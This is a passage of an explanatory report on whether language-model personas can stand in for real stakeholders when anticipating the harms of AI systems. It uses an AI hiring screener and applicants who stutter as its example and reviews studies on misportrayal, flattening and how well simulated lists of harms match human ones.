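# Can simulated stakeholders from language models anticipate who an AI deployment will harm?

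## What simulated stakeholders are and what anticipating harm requires

A simulated stakeholder is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to answer as a person or role that an AI system may affect. Developers and researchers use simulated stakeholders to anticipate harm, which means working out before a system's release whom it may harm, how, and how badly. The established method is to ask people, in interviews, surveys, workshops and trials. With a simulation, the developer gives a model a written description of a person and reads its answers. How closely those answers resemble what the real person would have said or done is an empirical question. This question matters most for marginalized groups, who bear a disproportionate share of the harm, according to research reviewed in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues,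 2022).

Suppose an employer is about to buy an AI hiring screener. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how these products usually work. The applicant logs in to a website, gets a fixed question and a short time to prepare, and records an answer within a strict time limit. Software then scores the recording from signals such as word choice, pitch and eye contact. *Cripping AI* (2026) reports that speech systems optimized for fluency and speed often have great difficulty with people who stutter. *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes an imagined applicant whose stutter pushes her fifteen seconds past the limit, and the algorithm discards her. The employer would like to know about problems like these before the first real interview, and it can ask a language model to play an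 applicant who stutters.

### How a model comes to play someone

A persona prompt is the part of the prompt that tells the model whom to play. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) sorted the persona prompts used in 47 papers. Some address the model directly ("You are a..."), some ask it to think of a person described in the third person, and some open a mock interview in which the person has already stated her gender or race. The prompts give demographic details as a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), as labelled fields, or only through a title and surname such as Ms. Garcia. These three forms of address and three ways of giving details make nine combinations, and the same models portrayed the same groups differently depending on which combination was used.

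In the hiring case, the persona might be "You are a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor, you stutter, and you have applied for a manager's post." The task comes after the persona and determines what the developer gets back. The model may be asked to answer a survey question (such as how fair the interview is, from 1 to 5), rate how serious a mishap would be, list ways the screener might hurt the applicant, or write the applicant's side of a conversation with the screener.

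The names vary by field. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists "silicon samples", "simulated participants" and "synthetic AI participants", among others. In this report, a synthetic sample is a set of simulated survey respondents, a simulated user is a model that plays the user in a conversation with a system under test, and a digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person.

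Companies already work this way. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve cases for industry partners in which simulated people answered surveys, browsed websites, talked to chatbots and operated apps. In one case, 200 personas from each of four specialist roles, including oncology pharmacists and molecular pathologists, screened the same patient record for a clinical trial. Their priorities followed their profession almost perfectly. Cramér's *V*, a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.928, and it fell to 0.063 without the persona descriptions. The persona prompt therefore has a very large effect on the output, but this doesn't show that real specialists would differ in the same way. A model working from a caricature of each profession would also produce a high figure, quite possibly higher than real pharmacists and pathologists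 would. Only a comparison with real specialists could show whether the personas are accurate or caricatures.

### Why developers want them

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen papers and products that explored replacing human participants with models. Fourteen cited speed and scale as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited the diversity of the data, and six cited protecting participants from harm. One of the sixteen estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on MTurk, a standard online platform for recruiting participants.

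The people a harm assessment most needs are also the most expensive to recruit. An employer can find fifty job applicants more easily than fifty applicants who stutter. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, write that assembling representative groups of end users, regulators and marginalized stakeholders is often infeasible for the organizations that assess AI risks. Zhu and colleagues add that traits are correlated in real populations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, and that testing an unproven design on existing customers can damage the relationship with them.

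Another reason to simulate stakeholders is to spare people distress. One proposal reviewed by Agnew and colleagues gives the example of experiments on what to say to a suicidal person, and few would object to trying those on a model first. But trying to spare people distress can also exclude them from work they want to do. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people targeted by stereotypes tried to provoke a model into harmful output. Many had joined to learn about AI's hidden dangers, and they said they were satisfied with what they learned.

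The diversity motive deserves the most suspicion because it leads developers to simulate the groups they know least about. They will therefore have trouble noticing misportrayal, where the model presents a group as outsiders see it, or flattening, where it presents less variety than the group has.

### Four tasks under one name

Anticipating harm involves four tasks: naming the affected groups, describing the harm, judging its severity, and behaving as those people would when using the system. Success at one does not imply success at another, and the evidence on each comes from different kinds of study.

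| Task | In the hiring case | Sections with the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the affected groups | Does anyone think of applicants who stutter? | Lists of harms from simulated stakeholders and from people; What affected people and those close to them notice |
| Describing the harm | What happens to them, and how? | The same two sections |
| Judging its severity | How bad is a wrongful rejection, or having to disguise a stutter? | Judging how harmful something is; less directly, Surveys, Do fuller profiles and digital twins help, and Correcting a simulation with a small human sample |
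| Behaving as they would | Does the simulated applicant pause, repeat and run over time? | Simulated users and simulated deployments compared with real use |

An affected group consists of the people who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. The easiest mistake in naming these groups is to treat "stakeholder" as meaning "user". The user of a hiring screener is ordinarily the recruiter who reads the scores. If the software only sorts CVs, the applicant may never learn that it exists. In a video interview, she operates part of it but did not choose it. Her family never use it, but if she is rejected they lose a wage they were counting on.

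Researchers classify stakeholders in different ways. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, count the applicant and the hiring manager as direct stakeholders, and the applicant's family, future applicants and society at large as indirect ones. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, separate active stakeholders, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, from passive ones such as decision subjects and local communities. The *ECHO* division is useful because it separates the recruiter from the applicant, whose interests often conflict.

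A long stakeholder list can still leave out the people an AI system is used on. The longer of two starting lists in the tool that Zhou and colleagues built includes clinicians, judges and HR professionals, but no patients, defendants or job applicants. The tool then prompts the model, in each role, to list other stakeholders who are significantly affected by the AI system or have influence over it. It repeats this for each new role until no new ones appear or it reaches a set limit. Job applicants will probably appear after a round or two. To list applicants who stutter, the model would have to divide that group further, which the prompt doesn't tell it to do.

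### Describing the harm

Much of the field classifies harms using the five-type taxonomy that Shelby and colleagues drew from 172 articles and frameworks.

| Harm type | Meaning | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a group | The screener rejects a qualified applicant who stutters |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some people because of who they are | The speech recognizer garbles her answers, and she has to change how she talks |
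| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's agency, privacy or well-being | The software infers a disability she had chosen not to mention |
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a group | The scoring treats fluent speech as a sign of competence |
| Social-system | Effects on society at large, such as deeper inequality | Many employers buy the same screener, and people who stutter lose access to whole occupations |

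One harm can lead to another. In an example from Shelby and colleagues, poor service becomes an allocative harm because a bad transcript of a job application video can lose the applicant the job. Social-system harms build up over many decisions, and people often feel them only indirectly, so no single applicant, real or simulated, is well placed to report them from her own interview.

A model given a taxonomy can fill in its categories more easily than it can find the concerns that applicants themselves raise. Kameswaran and colleagues spoke with 19 disabled people, nine of whom had been through an AI interview. Some expected lower scores for unusual speech or eye contact, a concern an outsider might guess. Participants also described the labor of masking, which means monitoring one's gestures, tone and answers to pass as non-disabled. Many said they normally use an interview to judge the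 employer, watching how the interviewer reacts to a limp or a guide dog before deciding whether to take the job. They can't do this in a recorded interview. One could classify this loss as allocative harm, because information is withheld, or as interpersonal harm, because applicants lose agency, but starting from either label probably wouldn't have led anyone to it.

### Judging severity and behaving like the user

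A severity rating starts from a harm that somebody has already described. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a model to rate scenarios because having lay stakeholders evaluate every one, though ideal, was too slow and expensive at the scale of the simulation. The researchers aligned the model with human ratings of severity, magnitude and plausibility. Their broader dataset held 234 scenarios, each rated by about six or seven people. Close agreement with such ratings would show that the model can stand in for those raters on finished scenarios, but not that it could have thought of the scenarios itself. A panel of six or seven will also usually contain nobody from a small minority.

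A simulated user's behavior can also expose a problem that the user never states. Zhu and colleagues tested a car assistant with 50 simulated users, each in two versions that differed only in whether the user volunteered preferences or gave them when asked. In a task about canceling a stop on the route, the assistant satisfied the preferences of users who volunteered them 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model that played the user. However, the researchers chose which trait to vary, so they had identified the group at risk themselves.

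A text-only simulation can't reproduce the harm to the applicant who stutters, because that harm starts when the speech recognizer transcribes her speech wrongly. The simulated applicant produces clean sentences, so the recognizer never runs. Agnew and colleagues point out more generally that reaction times, facial expressions and pupil dilation have no natural counterpart in text, though they allow that models able to handle sound and images may eventually help. If asked to list dangers, the same text model might well put transcription errors near the top, and so describe the harm even though it can't behave like the person who suffers it.

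### Replacing people or preparing to work with them

How good a simulation has to be depends on how the developer uses it. A developer can replace affected people, using simulated answers instead of interviews or a survey and checking no further, or can use the simulation to prepare or supplement work with those people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) is an example of preparation. Before any human answers a survey question, researchers read the model's reasoning to see whether simulated respondents from different demographic groups understand the question in the same way. Zhou and colleagues offer their tool's list of risks as a starting point for workshops, and Zhu and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test with people.

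A simulation that replaces real stakeholders needs high coverage and low subgroup error, because no one is consulted afterward who could point out the harms it missed. Coverage is the share of harms named by people that the simulation also names. Subgroup error is the gap between simulated and real answers for one group, as distinct from the whole population. A population average can hide subgroup error. If one applicant in a hundred stutters and the simulation overstates how fair those applicants find the interview by two points on a five-point scale, the overall mean shifts by only 0.02 points.

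Agnew and colleagues grant that better models may overcome the practical faults, but they argue that accuracy would not be enough. Their deeper objection is that simulated participants lack the power real ones have to refuse, withdraw, object or go to a regulator.

A real but disputed case resembles the hiring example and supports these points. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman with a deaf accent who worked for the software company Intuit. The ACLU alleges that in 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that video interviews from the vendor HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. In 2024 she applied for promotion, Intuit required her to take a HireVue interview, and she did not get the job. The feedback advised her to "practice active listening". Intuit told HR Dive, a trade news site,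 that the allegations are "entirely without merit" and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If the ACLU is right, a simulated applicant who raised the same concern in 2023 would have added nothing, because Intuit already had the warning and still went on to face a complaint from a person with standing to bring one.

Supplementing real participants requires less of the model. A false item on the list wastes some reading time, and participants can still add a missing one if they take part and are free to go beyond what the model produced, though neither condition is certain to hold. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that even a simulation everyone acknowledges to be provisional can become a baseline for later decisions once it enters the policy record. They also argue that communities participate in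 substance only if they help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, not if they just review the output after the run. By that standard, an employer who shows an applicant who stutters a finished list of simulated complaints has consulted her, but she would have participated only if she had helped decide whom to simulate and what to ask them.

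## Why a model may misrepresent the people it plays

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) tested whether OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 could stand in for social groups. Their paper, *Out of One, Many*, coined the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output match those in real subgroups of people. They proposed that GPT-3 contained many slants, rather than the one overall slant that critics at the time tended to describe, and that a suitable description at the start of the prompt would select the right one.

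"Out of One, Many" took real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and turned each one's details into a first-person backstory ("Racially, I am white. I am male."). GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...". The share of people who cast a vote *V* is the sum, over all backstories *B*, of *P*(*V* | *B*) × *P*(*B*). The survey supplies *P*(*B*), the mix of people in the population, which corrects for the unrepresentative mix of internet users in the model's training data. The model supplies *P*(*V* | *B*), the chance that someone with that backstory votes that way, and the method works only if the model gets this right.

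GPT-3's simulated votes mostly matched the votes people reported. The correlation between the two, where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. In another test, people read short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans and guessed whether a human had written them. They guessed "human" for 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

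Voting was a favorable case, however, because the backstories included party and ideology, which come close to determining an American's vote. Among independents who leaned to neither party, the correlation was 0.31 and 0.41 in the first two elections and 0.02 in 2020. Among Black respondents, GPT-3 named the right candidate at least 94% of the time, but always answering "the Democrat" would probably have been about as accurate. Argyle and colleagues wanted researchers to establish fidelity for each topic and group before relying on it. Nobody has done that for how applicants who stutter view timed interviews, and no item in a backstory predicts those views as well as party predicts a vote.

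### The argument against

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives reasons to expect *P*(*V* | *B*) to be inaccurate when *B* names an identity.

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text. Developers collect most of it from the web, where writers seldom state who they are. A blind woman who posts about immigration usually has no reason to mention that she is blind, so the model cannot connect her opinion with blindness. The words "a blind person" appear mostly in passages about blind people, many of them written by sighted people. A persona prompt that contains those words will therefore draw on outsiders' descriptions at least as much as on blind people's own. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision,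 it wrote that it could not fully see the faces of people at the border. The argument may also explain why voting was easy to simulate, since people who argue about politics online often state their party.

Flattening is easiest to see in numbers. In an invented example, 100 applicants who stutter and 100 simulated applicants rate the fairness of a recorded interview.

| | 1 (very unfair) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very fair) | Mean |
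|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 40 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Simulated applicants | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

An employer who compares only the means will think the simulation is perfect. But it leaves out the 40 people who found the interview very unfair, whom a harm assessment most needs to hear from. It also leaves out the 20 who thought it fair, some of whom may prefer talking to a camera over talking to a stranger. Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to how developers train models, which they think rewards the most likely answer and so discourages a wide range of answers.

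Their third concern is essentializing, which means treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains what a person thinks and does. The persona prompt itself introduces this problem. Anyone who writes "answer as a Black woman" assumes that this identity changes the answer, and the model will supply a difference whether or not one exists. GPT-4 opened some of its answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and some as a White man with "Hey buddy". In the hiring case, a simulated applicant who stutters will probably bring every question back to the stutter, while a real one might care more about the salary.

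### Testing it on 3,200 people

Wang and colleagues chose 16 identities, covering race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. For each, they recruited 100 Americans who held the identity and 100 who did not, 3,200 people in all. Members answered as themselves, and non-members imitated them. In the summer of 2023, four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones) each produced 100 answers per identity.

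The nine questions were of four kinds. One asked what it is like to have the identity in America today. Two asked about politics. Three were annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive, and three asked for ideas or reactions that a designer might want many of. People and models answered mostly in their own words. The researchers used six measures to decide whether a model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'. These measures were based on shared words, similarity of meaning and position on a five-point scale. Six measures on four models give 24 comparisons per identity for a single question and 48 for the two political questions together.

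When the models were asked what it is like to have the identity, their answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On questions about politics, the counts out of 48 were 27 and 32 for the same two groups, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women. The annotation tasks showed no such effect, because the identity hardly changed the answers of either people or models.

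The highest count, 23 of 24 on the question about living with the identity, was for White people, so misportrayal doesn't simply track disadvantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that it depends on who names the identity. White Americans rarely mention that they are White, but other people do, and outsiders also do much of the talking about non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The consequences are different for groups that others have long spoken for.

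These counts show how consistent the tilt is but give little information about its size. In many cases the members and their human imitators did not differ significantly, so a model can be "closer to the imitators" by a very small margin. The evidence for flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than real members did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. Simulated non-binary people repeatedly complained that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

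One of the questions that called for ideas was about anticipating harm: what might go wrong with an app that lets people rent other people's personalities? Here the researchers compared kinds of persona by counting the distinct answers each produced. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without personas based on race, gender, age or disability. Personas made of random personal details (a cat named George, a favorite meal) usually did best, though one measure overstated their range because the details leaked into the answers. A developer who only wants a longer list of ideas can therefore leave demographic labels out. The test did not check whether the longer list contains the harms that a particular group would name.

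Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to replace "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This brought most models' answers closer to those of real Black participants, but differences remained. Names helped less for White personas, and a name can't indicate that someone has a stutter. The second remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

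### Where the variety goes

Wang and colleagues expected both faults to persist as long as developers train models to predict web text. That explanation is incomplete for flattening, because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, should on its own preserve variety. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% no, a model that predicts 70/30 incurs an average penalty of 0.61. A model that predicts 99/1 incurs 1.39, because it gives too little probability to the minority answer.

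Much of the narrowing happens in post-training, when developers take a base model trained to continue text and teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, followed one open model, OLMo-2, through these stages. At each stage, they told it to produce answers in stated proportions and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match those proportions. That share rose at every step, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end. In another model family, extra training on ordinary text did not increase the error, but instruction training more than doubled it.

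A model can describe a distribution accurately even when its individual answers don't follow it. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 trials, but it gave 70/30 when asked to describe the distribution. On opinion surveys, asking once for the full distribution of answers came more than twice as close to the real results as simulating 100 respondents. So an employer might learn more by asking a model what share of applicants who stutter would give each answer to a question than by asking it to play them one at a time.

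Base models keep more variety than post-trained models, but they also misrepresent differences between groups. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found the greater variety in continuations of Reddit discussions. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where they mostly agree. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained ones roughly doubled them, as one would expect if they were playing stereotypes. The groups were defined by party, ideology, income and religion, so nobody yet knows whether the same holds for disability.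 The leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't test those either.

Using more personas doesn't help much. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country and hobbies. They then compared the models' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people. Nearly all the models gave answers that clustered together, while people's answers were more spread out, and going from 50 personas to 1,100 barely changed this. The models that followed their assigned personalities most closely also exaggerated the differences between those personalities the most. On moral questions, however, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in its answers, so the models hardly caricatured liberals and conservatives. Essentializing seems to depend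 on the question as well as the persona.

### Portraits and opinions come apart

Lutz and colleagues also measured how persona prompts affect the way five open models portray 15 combinations of race and gender. The models wrote a self-description in each role. The self-descriptions of nonbinary personas were the least varied and contained the most words that set them apart from those of White or male personas. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also fared badly. The models tended to use words like "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas and "heritage" for nearly all personas who weren't White. They sometimes switched from English to another language when playing Hispanic people, though every prompt was in English. Introducing the persona by name or through a mock interview reduced the stereotyping.

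Models do not portray marginalized groups worse on every task, because their survey answers show a different ranking. When the same models answered opinion questions, the simulated answers were closest to the real ones for Black personas and furthest for White personas. In the best model, the average distance was about 0.12 for Black personas and 0.15 to 0.16 for White personas, compared with 0.25 for random answers. One possible explanation is that a model's default opinions are already closer to some groups' averages, so the persona needs to shift them less. A model can get a group's opinions roughly right and still describe its members in clichés, so validating a simulation on opinion polls does not validate its stories about harm.

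The comparison is also incomplete because the survey data did not identify nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents, leaving no real opinions to compare for two of the three groups with the most stereotyped self-descriptions. Nobody collected self-descriptions from people, so the study ranks the groups against each other but does not establish how much variety a real group would show.

All these experiments fix the persona in advance. If the developer lets the model choose whom to play, some people may never appear. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models personality questionnaires that were already filled in and had them invent a person to fit each one. About 99% of the people GPT-4o invented were White. When the researchers set the score for "psychoticism" (a scale that covers coldness, hostility and disregard for convention) to its maximum, the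 share of non-binary people GPT-4o invented rose from 29% to 89%. GPT-3.5 showed almost no such shift. A harm assessment built on GPT-4o's original population would include hardly any applicants of color. With the psychoticism score at its maximum, it would include many non-binary people because the model associated their identity with a disordered personality.

### If the simulation were accurate

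Better models may fix some of this, but, as Agnew and colleagues argue, a simulated participant would still lack the power of a real one. They draw on Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation must redistribute power to those whom political and economic processes leave out. They divide participation into representation, which means making people's interests present and responding as those interests change, and inclusion, which means giving people power over the process. A simulation cannot offer inclusion, and it offers representation only in a weak sense. Its training text came from people, but a model that finished training before March 2018 would have missed that month's change in how social media users felt about privacy.

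A researcher interprets a participant's choice of 2 on a seven-point scale by imagining herself in the participant's place. If an alien selected the 2, she would have no idea what the choice meant. A language model is less foreign than an alien because it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues also doubt that a researcher can imagine herself in its place.

However, a person who spends ten minutes on an employer's survey has very little power beyond refusing or complaining. The argument from power is therefore weaker against replacing an anonymous poll than against replacing a panel of disabled applicants who could have stopped the purchase. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) responds to critics, including Agnew and colleagues, that theoretical arguments can settle only so much and that rigorous empirical tests are needed to assess the promise of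 simulation. This is right about accuracy, but no test of accuracy can show that the panel had a say in the purchase.

Wang and colleagues connect the issue to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) warns that people may come to trust a model's output over the lived experience of marginalized people. In the example with invented ratings, this could happen if a real applicant who stutters told the employer that the interview was very unfair. None of the 100 simulated applicants who stutter gave it the lowest rating, so the employer might conclude that she is an exception. In fact, 40 in 100 real applicants who stutter agree with her, but because of flattening, the simulation looks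 like evidence against her.

People who stand in for disabled people have misrepresented them before. Wang and colleagues describe studies that blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. They also describe relatives who speak for autistic people and push for medical treatment, when many autistic people would prefer accommodations and less stigma.

### Informing without representing

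A defender of simulation can accept all of this and claim only that, although the simulated applicant represents nobody, the employer may still learn something useful from her, much as they would from a textbook on stuttering.

Some recent tools are built on that distinction. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model describes how someone might use an interface, without trying to speak as a neurodivergent person. Designers can inspect and change the assumptions behind the description. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 qualitative researchers practiced on simulated interviewees before doing fieldwork. The researchers found gaps in their questions, and some reconsidered whom to interview. They also saw a danger that a fluent simulated answer can hide a weak question, and that themes generated in advance can influence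 how researchers interpret what real people later say.

The smaller claim holds up for harms that appear in a simulation. If a simulated applicant mentions transcription errors, the employer can run recordings of stuttered speech through the recognizer and count the errors. The result doesn't depend on where the suggestion came from. The claim does not hold up for harms missing from the simulation. Suppose no simulated applicant mentions the labor of masking a disability, which disabled people described in the interviews cited earlier. The employer can infer nothing from this omission, because misportrayal and flattening would produce it. Severity is also difficult, because recordings can't show how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it.

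### What to expect from the evidence

If this account is correct, simulated stakeholders should do well at naming harms that outsiders already write about, but worse at naming harms discussed mainly by the people affected. Each added persona should reveal fewer new harms. Simulated users should also behave more alike than real ones, and show too little of the hesitation, error and improvisation that cause a system to fail particular people.

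In surveys and harm ratings, a model is likely to reproduce the average answer more accurately than the spread of answers, and the first people it leaves out will probably be those who disagree with most of their own group. Post-trained models will probably tend to overstate differences between groups. Where real groups hardly differ, as in the annotation tasks, a persona prompt should add little. Errors are likely to be largest for groups that are written about mostly by outsiders, which need not be the smallest or most disadvantaged groups.

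On this account, a profile built from what a person has said about herself should reduce misportrayal, because it replaces an outsider's label with her own words. It should help less with anything the profile leaves out, where the model must still rely on what it associates with people like her. Because the error differs between groups, a small sample of real people should correct the simulation only for the groups it includes.

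## Lists of harms from simulated stakeholders and from people

The most direct way to test simulated stakeholders is to ask them and a group of people what could go wrong with a system, and compare the two lists. If *H* is the set of harms from people and *S* is the set from the simulation, coverage is |*H* ∩ *S*| / |*H*|, the share of harms in *H* that are also in *S*. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. For example, "the applicant loses the job" and "the timer runs out while the applicant is stuck on a word" could be counted as one harm or two.

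Coverage also depends on who wrote *H*. Suppose applicants name 50 harms of a hiring screener, and only applicants who stutter mention 5 of them. A simulation that finds 40 of the other 45 harms has 80% coverage overall, even if it finds none of those 5.

### A grid of stakeholders and failures

AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which Buçinca and colleagues published in 2023, is an early tool of this kind. It uses an ethical matrix, a grid that ethicists developed to assess biotechnology in food production. Each row is a stakeholder, and each column is a way the AI system might fail. The 16 columns cover every combination of four choices: whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, whether it happens once or repeatedly, whether it is egregious or of unstated severity, and whether the question names a type of harm (such as financial strain) or leaves it open.

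For each cell, the tool writes a vignette, a short fictional scenario. In a hiring vignette, the reader might be an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and completes a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because...". Crowdworkers and GPT-3 completed the same vignettes, three times each. The vignettes covered hiring, loans, content moderation, disease diagnosis and software that checks employees' messages for toxic language. The 98 crowdworkers were in North America and took part in the summer of 2022.

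The well-known figure of 4,113 completions counts answers from both people and GPT-3, and many of them repeat the same harm. Buçinca and colleagues judged 7% of the answers meaningless, most of them written by crowdworkers, and sorted the rest into more than 50 types of harm. They then counted how many types each source found per stakeholder. The overlap is the crowd's count plus GPT-3's count, minus the number of distinct types the two found in total.

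| Scenario | Crowd | GPT-3 | Together | Found by both | GPT-3's coverage of the crowd's types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 76% |
| Employee messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 63% |
| Loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 62% |
| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 60% |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 59% |

(The first three columns are averages per stakeholder. All figures are rounded.)

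GPT-3 therefore found roughly 60% to 75% of the types of harm that the crowd found. Its coverage of specific harms must be lower, because the types are very broad. "Economic strain", for example, counts as found whatever caused it. Nobody knows how much of the first crowd's list a second crowd would have found, but the two lists would not have been identical, and 60% may be close to what a second crowd would reach.

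Buçinca and colleagues emphasize that the crowd and GPT-3 together found significantly more types of harm than either alone. But the combined list has about twice as many answers, and doubling the crowd would probably have produced some of the same gain. A better argument for using both is that they emphasized different harms. Overall, GPT-3's answers were more often about lost opportunities, poor service and well-being, while the crowd's were more often about legal trouble, damaged reputations and representational harms such as stereotyping. This difference was not statistically significant in the hiring scenario.

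The crowd was not a sample of affected people. Only 15% of those who answered a question about it believed that an AI system had ever harmed them, and Buçinca and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend to be young and white. AHA! also does not show that a model can find marginalized groups without help, because the researchers wrote the list of hiring stakeholders themselves, including applicants from racial, ethnic and gender minorities. They gave GPT-3 this list as an example to imitate for the other four scenarios and then edited its output.

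The grid's columns also limit which harms it covers, because each column is an error by the system. Applicants who mask a disability in front of the camera have to make that effort even if the software scores them correctly, so this harm fits no column. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that systems can also cause harm when they work as intended.

They showed the lists to nine professionals who specialize in responsible AI, and all nine found harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on human content moderators, and another said that "other applicants" are easily forgotten in hiring. But one considered emotional harm to applicants a feature of hiring in general and not of the AI system, so reviewers can still dismiss a harm that is on the list. Several also worried about the amount of reviewing, since users of the tool have to sort through hundreds of harms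 instead of thinking them up.

### When the benchmark has gaps of its own

News articles are another possible source for *H*. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) uses 91,930 English-language articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract descriptions of the technologies and any harms the articles mentioned. Four models then each generated one harm for each of 514 test descriptions. Two were the instruction-tuned models GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and two were versions of GPT-3 and Mistral-7B that the researchers had trained further on harms from other articles in the collection.

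The harms in the news fell into ten categories. GPT-4 named no harms in two of them: the safety of autonomous systems (such as self-driving cars) and AI-generated content (such as fake images that nobody can tell from real ones). Mistral-7B-Instruct also missed two. Economic harms such as job losses made up 25% of GPT-4's answers and 33% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's, but 10% of the harms in the news. The two models with extra training named harms in all ten categories.

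This is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it seems, because the two categories GPT-4 missed account for only about 16 of the 514 news harms, and GPT-4 gave only one answer per technology. A model that always gives the most obvious harm will skip rare categories, even if it would have included them in a list of ten. The models with extra training had also learned from the same kind of articles they were tested on, and 9% to 15% of their outputs were not harms.

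Allaham and Diakopoulos observe that none of the news categories in their benchmark covers alienation or loss of agency, although research on AI harms describes both. Disabled applicants described a similar harm when they said that a recorded interview gives them no chance to judge the employer. A simulation's score on this benchmark would be the same whether or not it named such a harm.

Outlets in the United States and India supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos expected some bias of this kind and recommend measuring it before relying on news data. The problem is worse than ordinary noise for marginalized groups because language models also learn partly from news. If journalists seldom interview people who stutter, for example, those people's concerns will be scarce in both the training text and the benchmark. The simulation and the benchmark can then agree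 closely because both leave out the same people.

### A network of simulated stakeholders

To look for less obvious harms, the tool that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026 has simulated stakeholders build on each other's ideas. In the search for stakeholders described earlier, each role proposes others, which can produce duplicates. To prevent this, the tool represents each role's meaning as a list of numbers and merges roles whose numbers are similar enough. This keeps the number of roles manageable, but depending on the threshold, it could also merge "job applicant who stutters" into "job applicant".

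The tool then turns the list into a network, with an arrow from each role to any role it proposed. It deletes weak links and breaks loops so that information flows in one direction. Zhou and colleagues preferred a small-world network, in which related roles form tight clusters and a few links connect distant clusters. In each round, a simulated stakeholder reads the risks written in the previous round by the roles that point to it, then writes its own.

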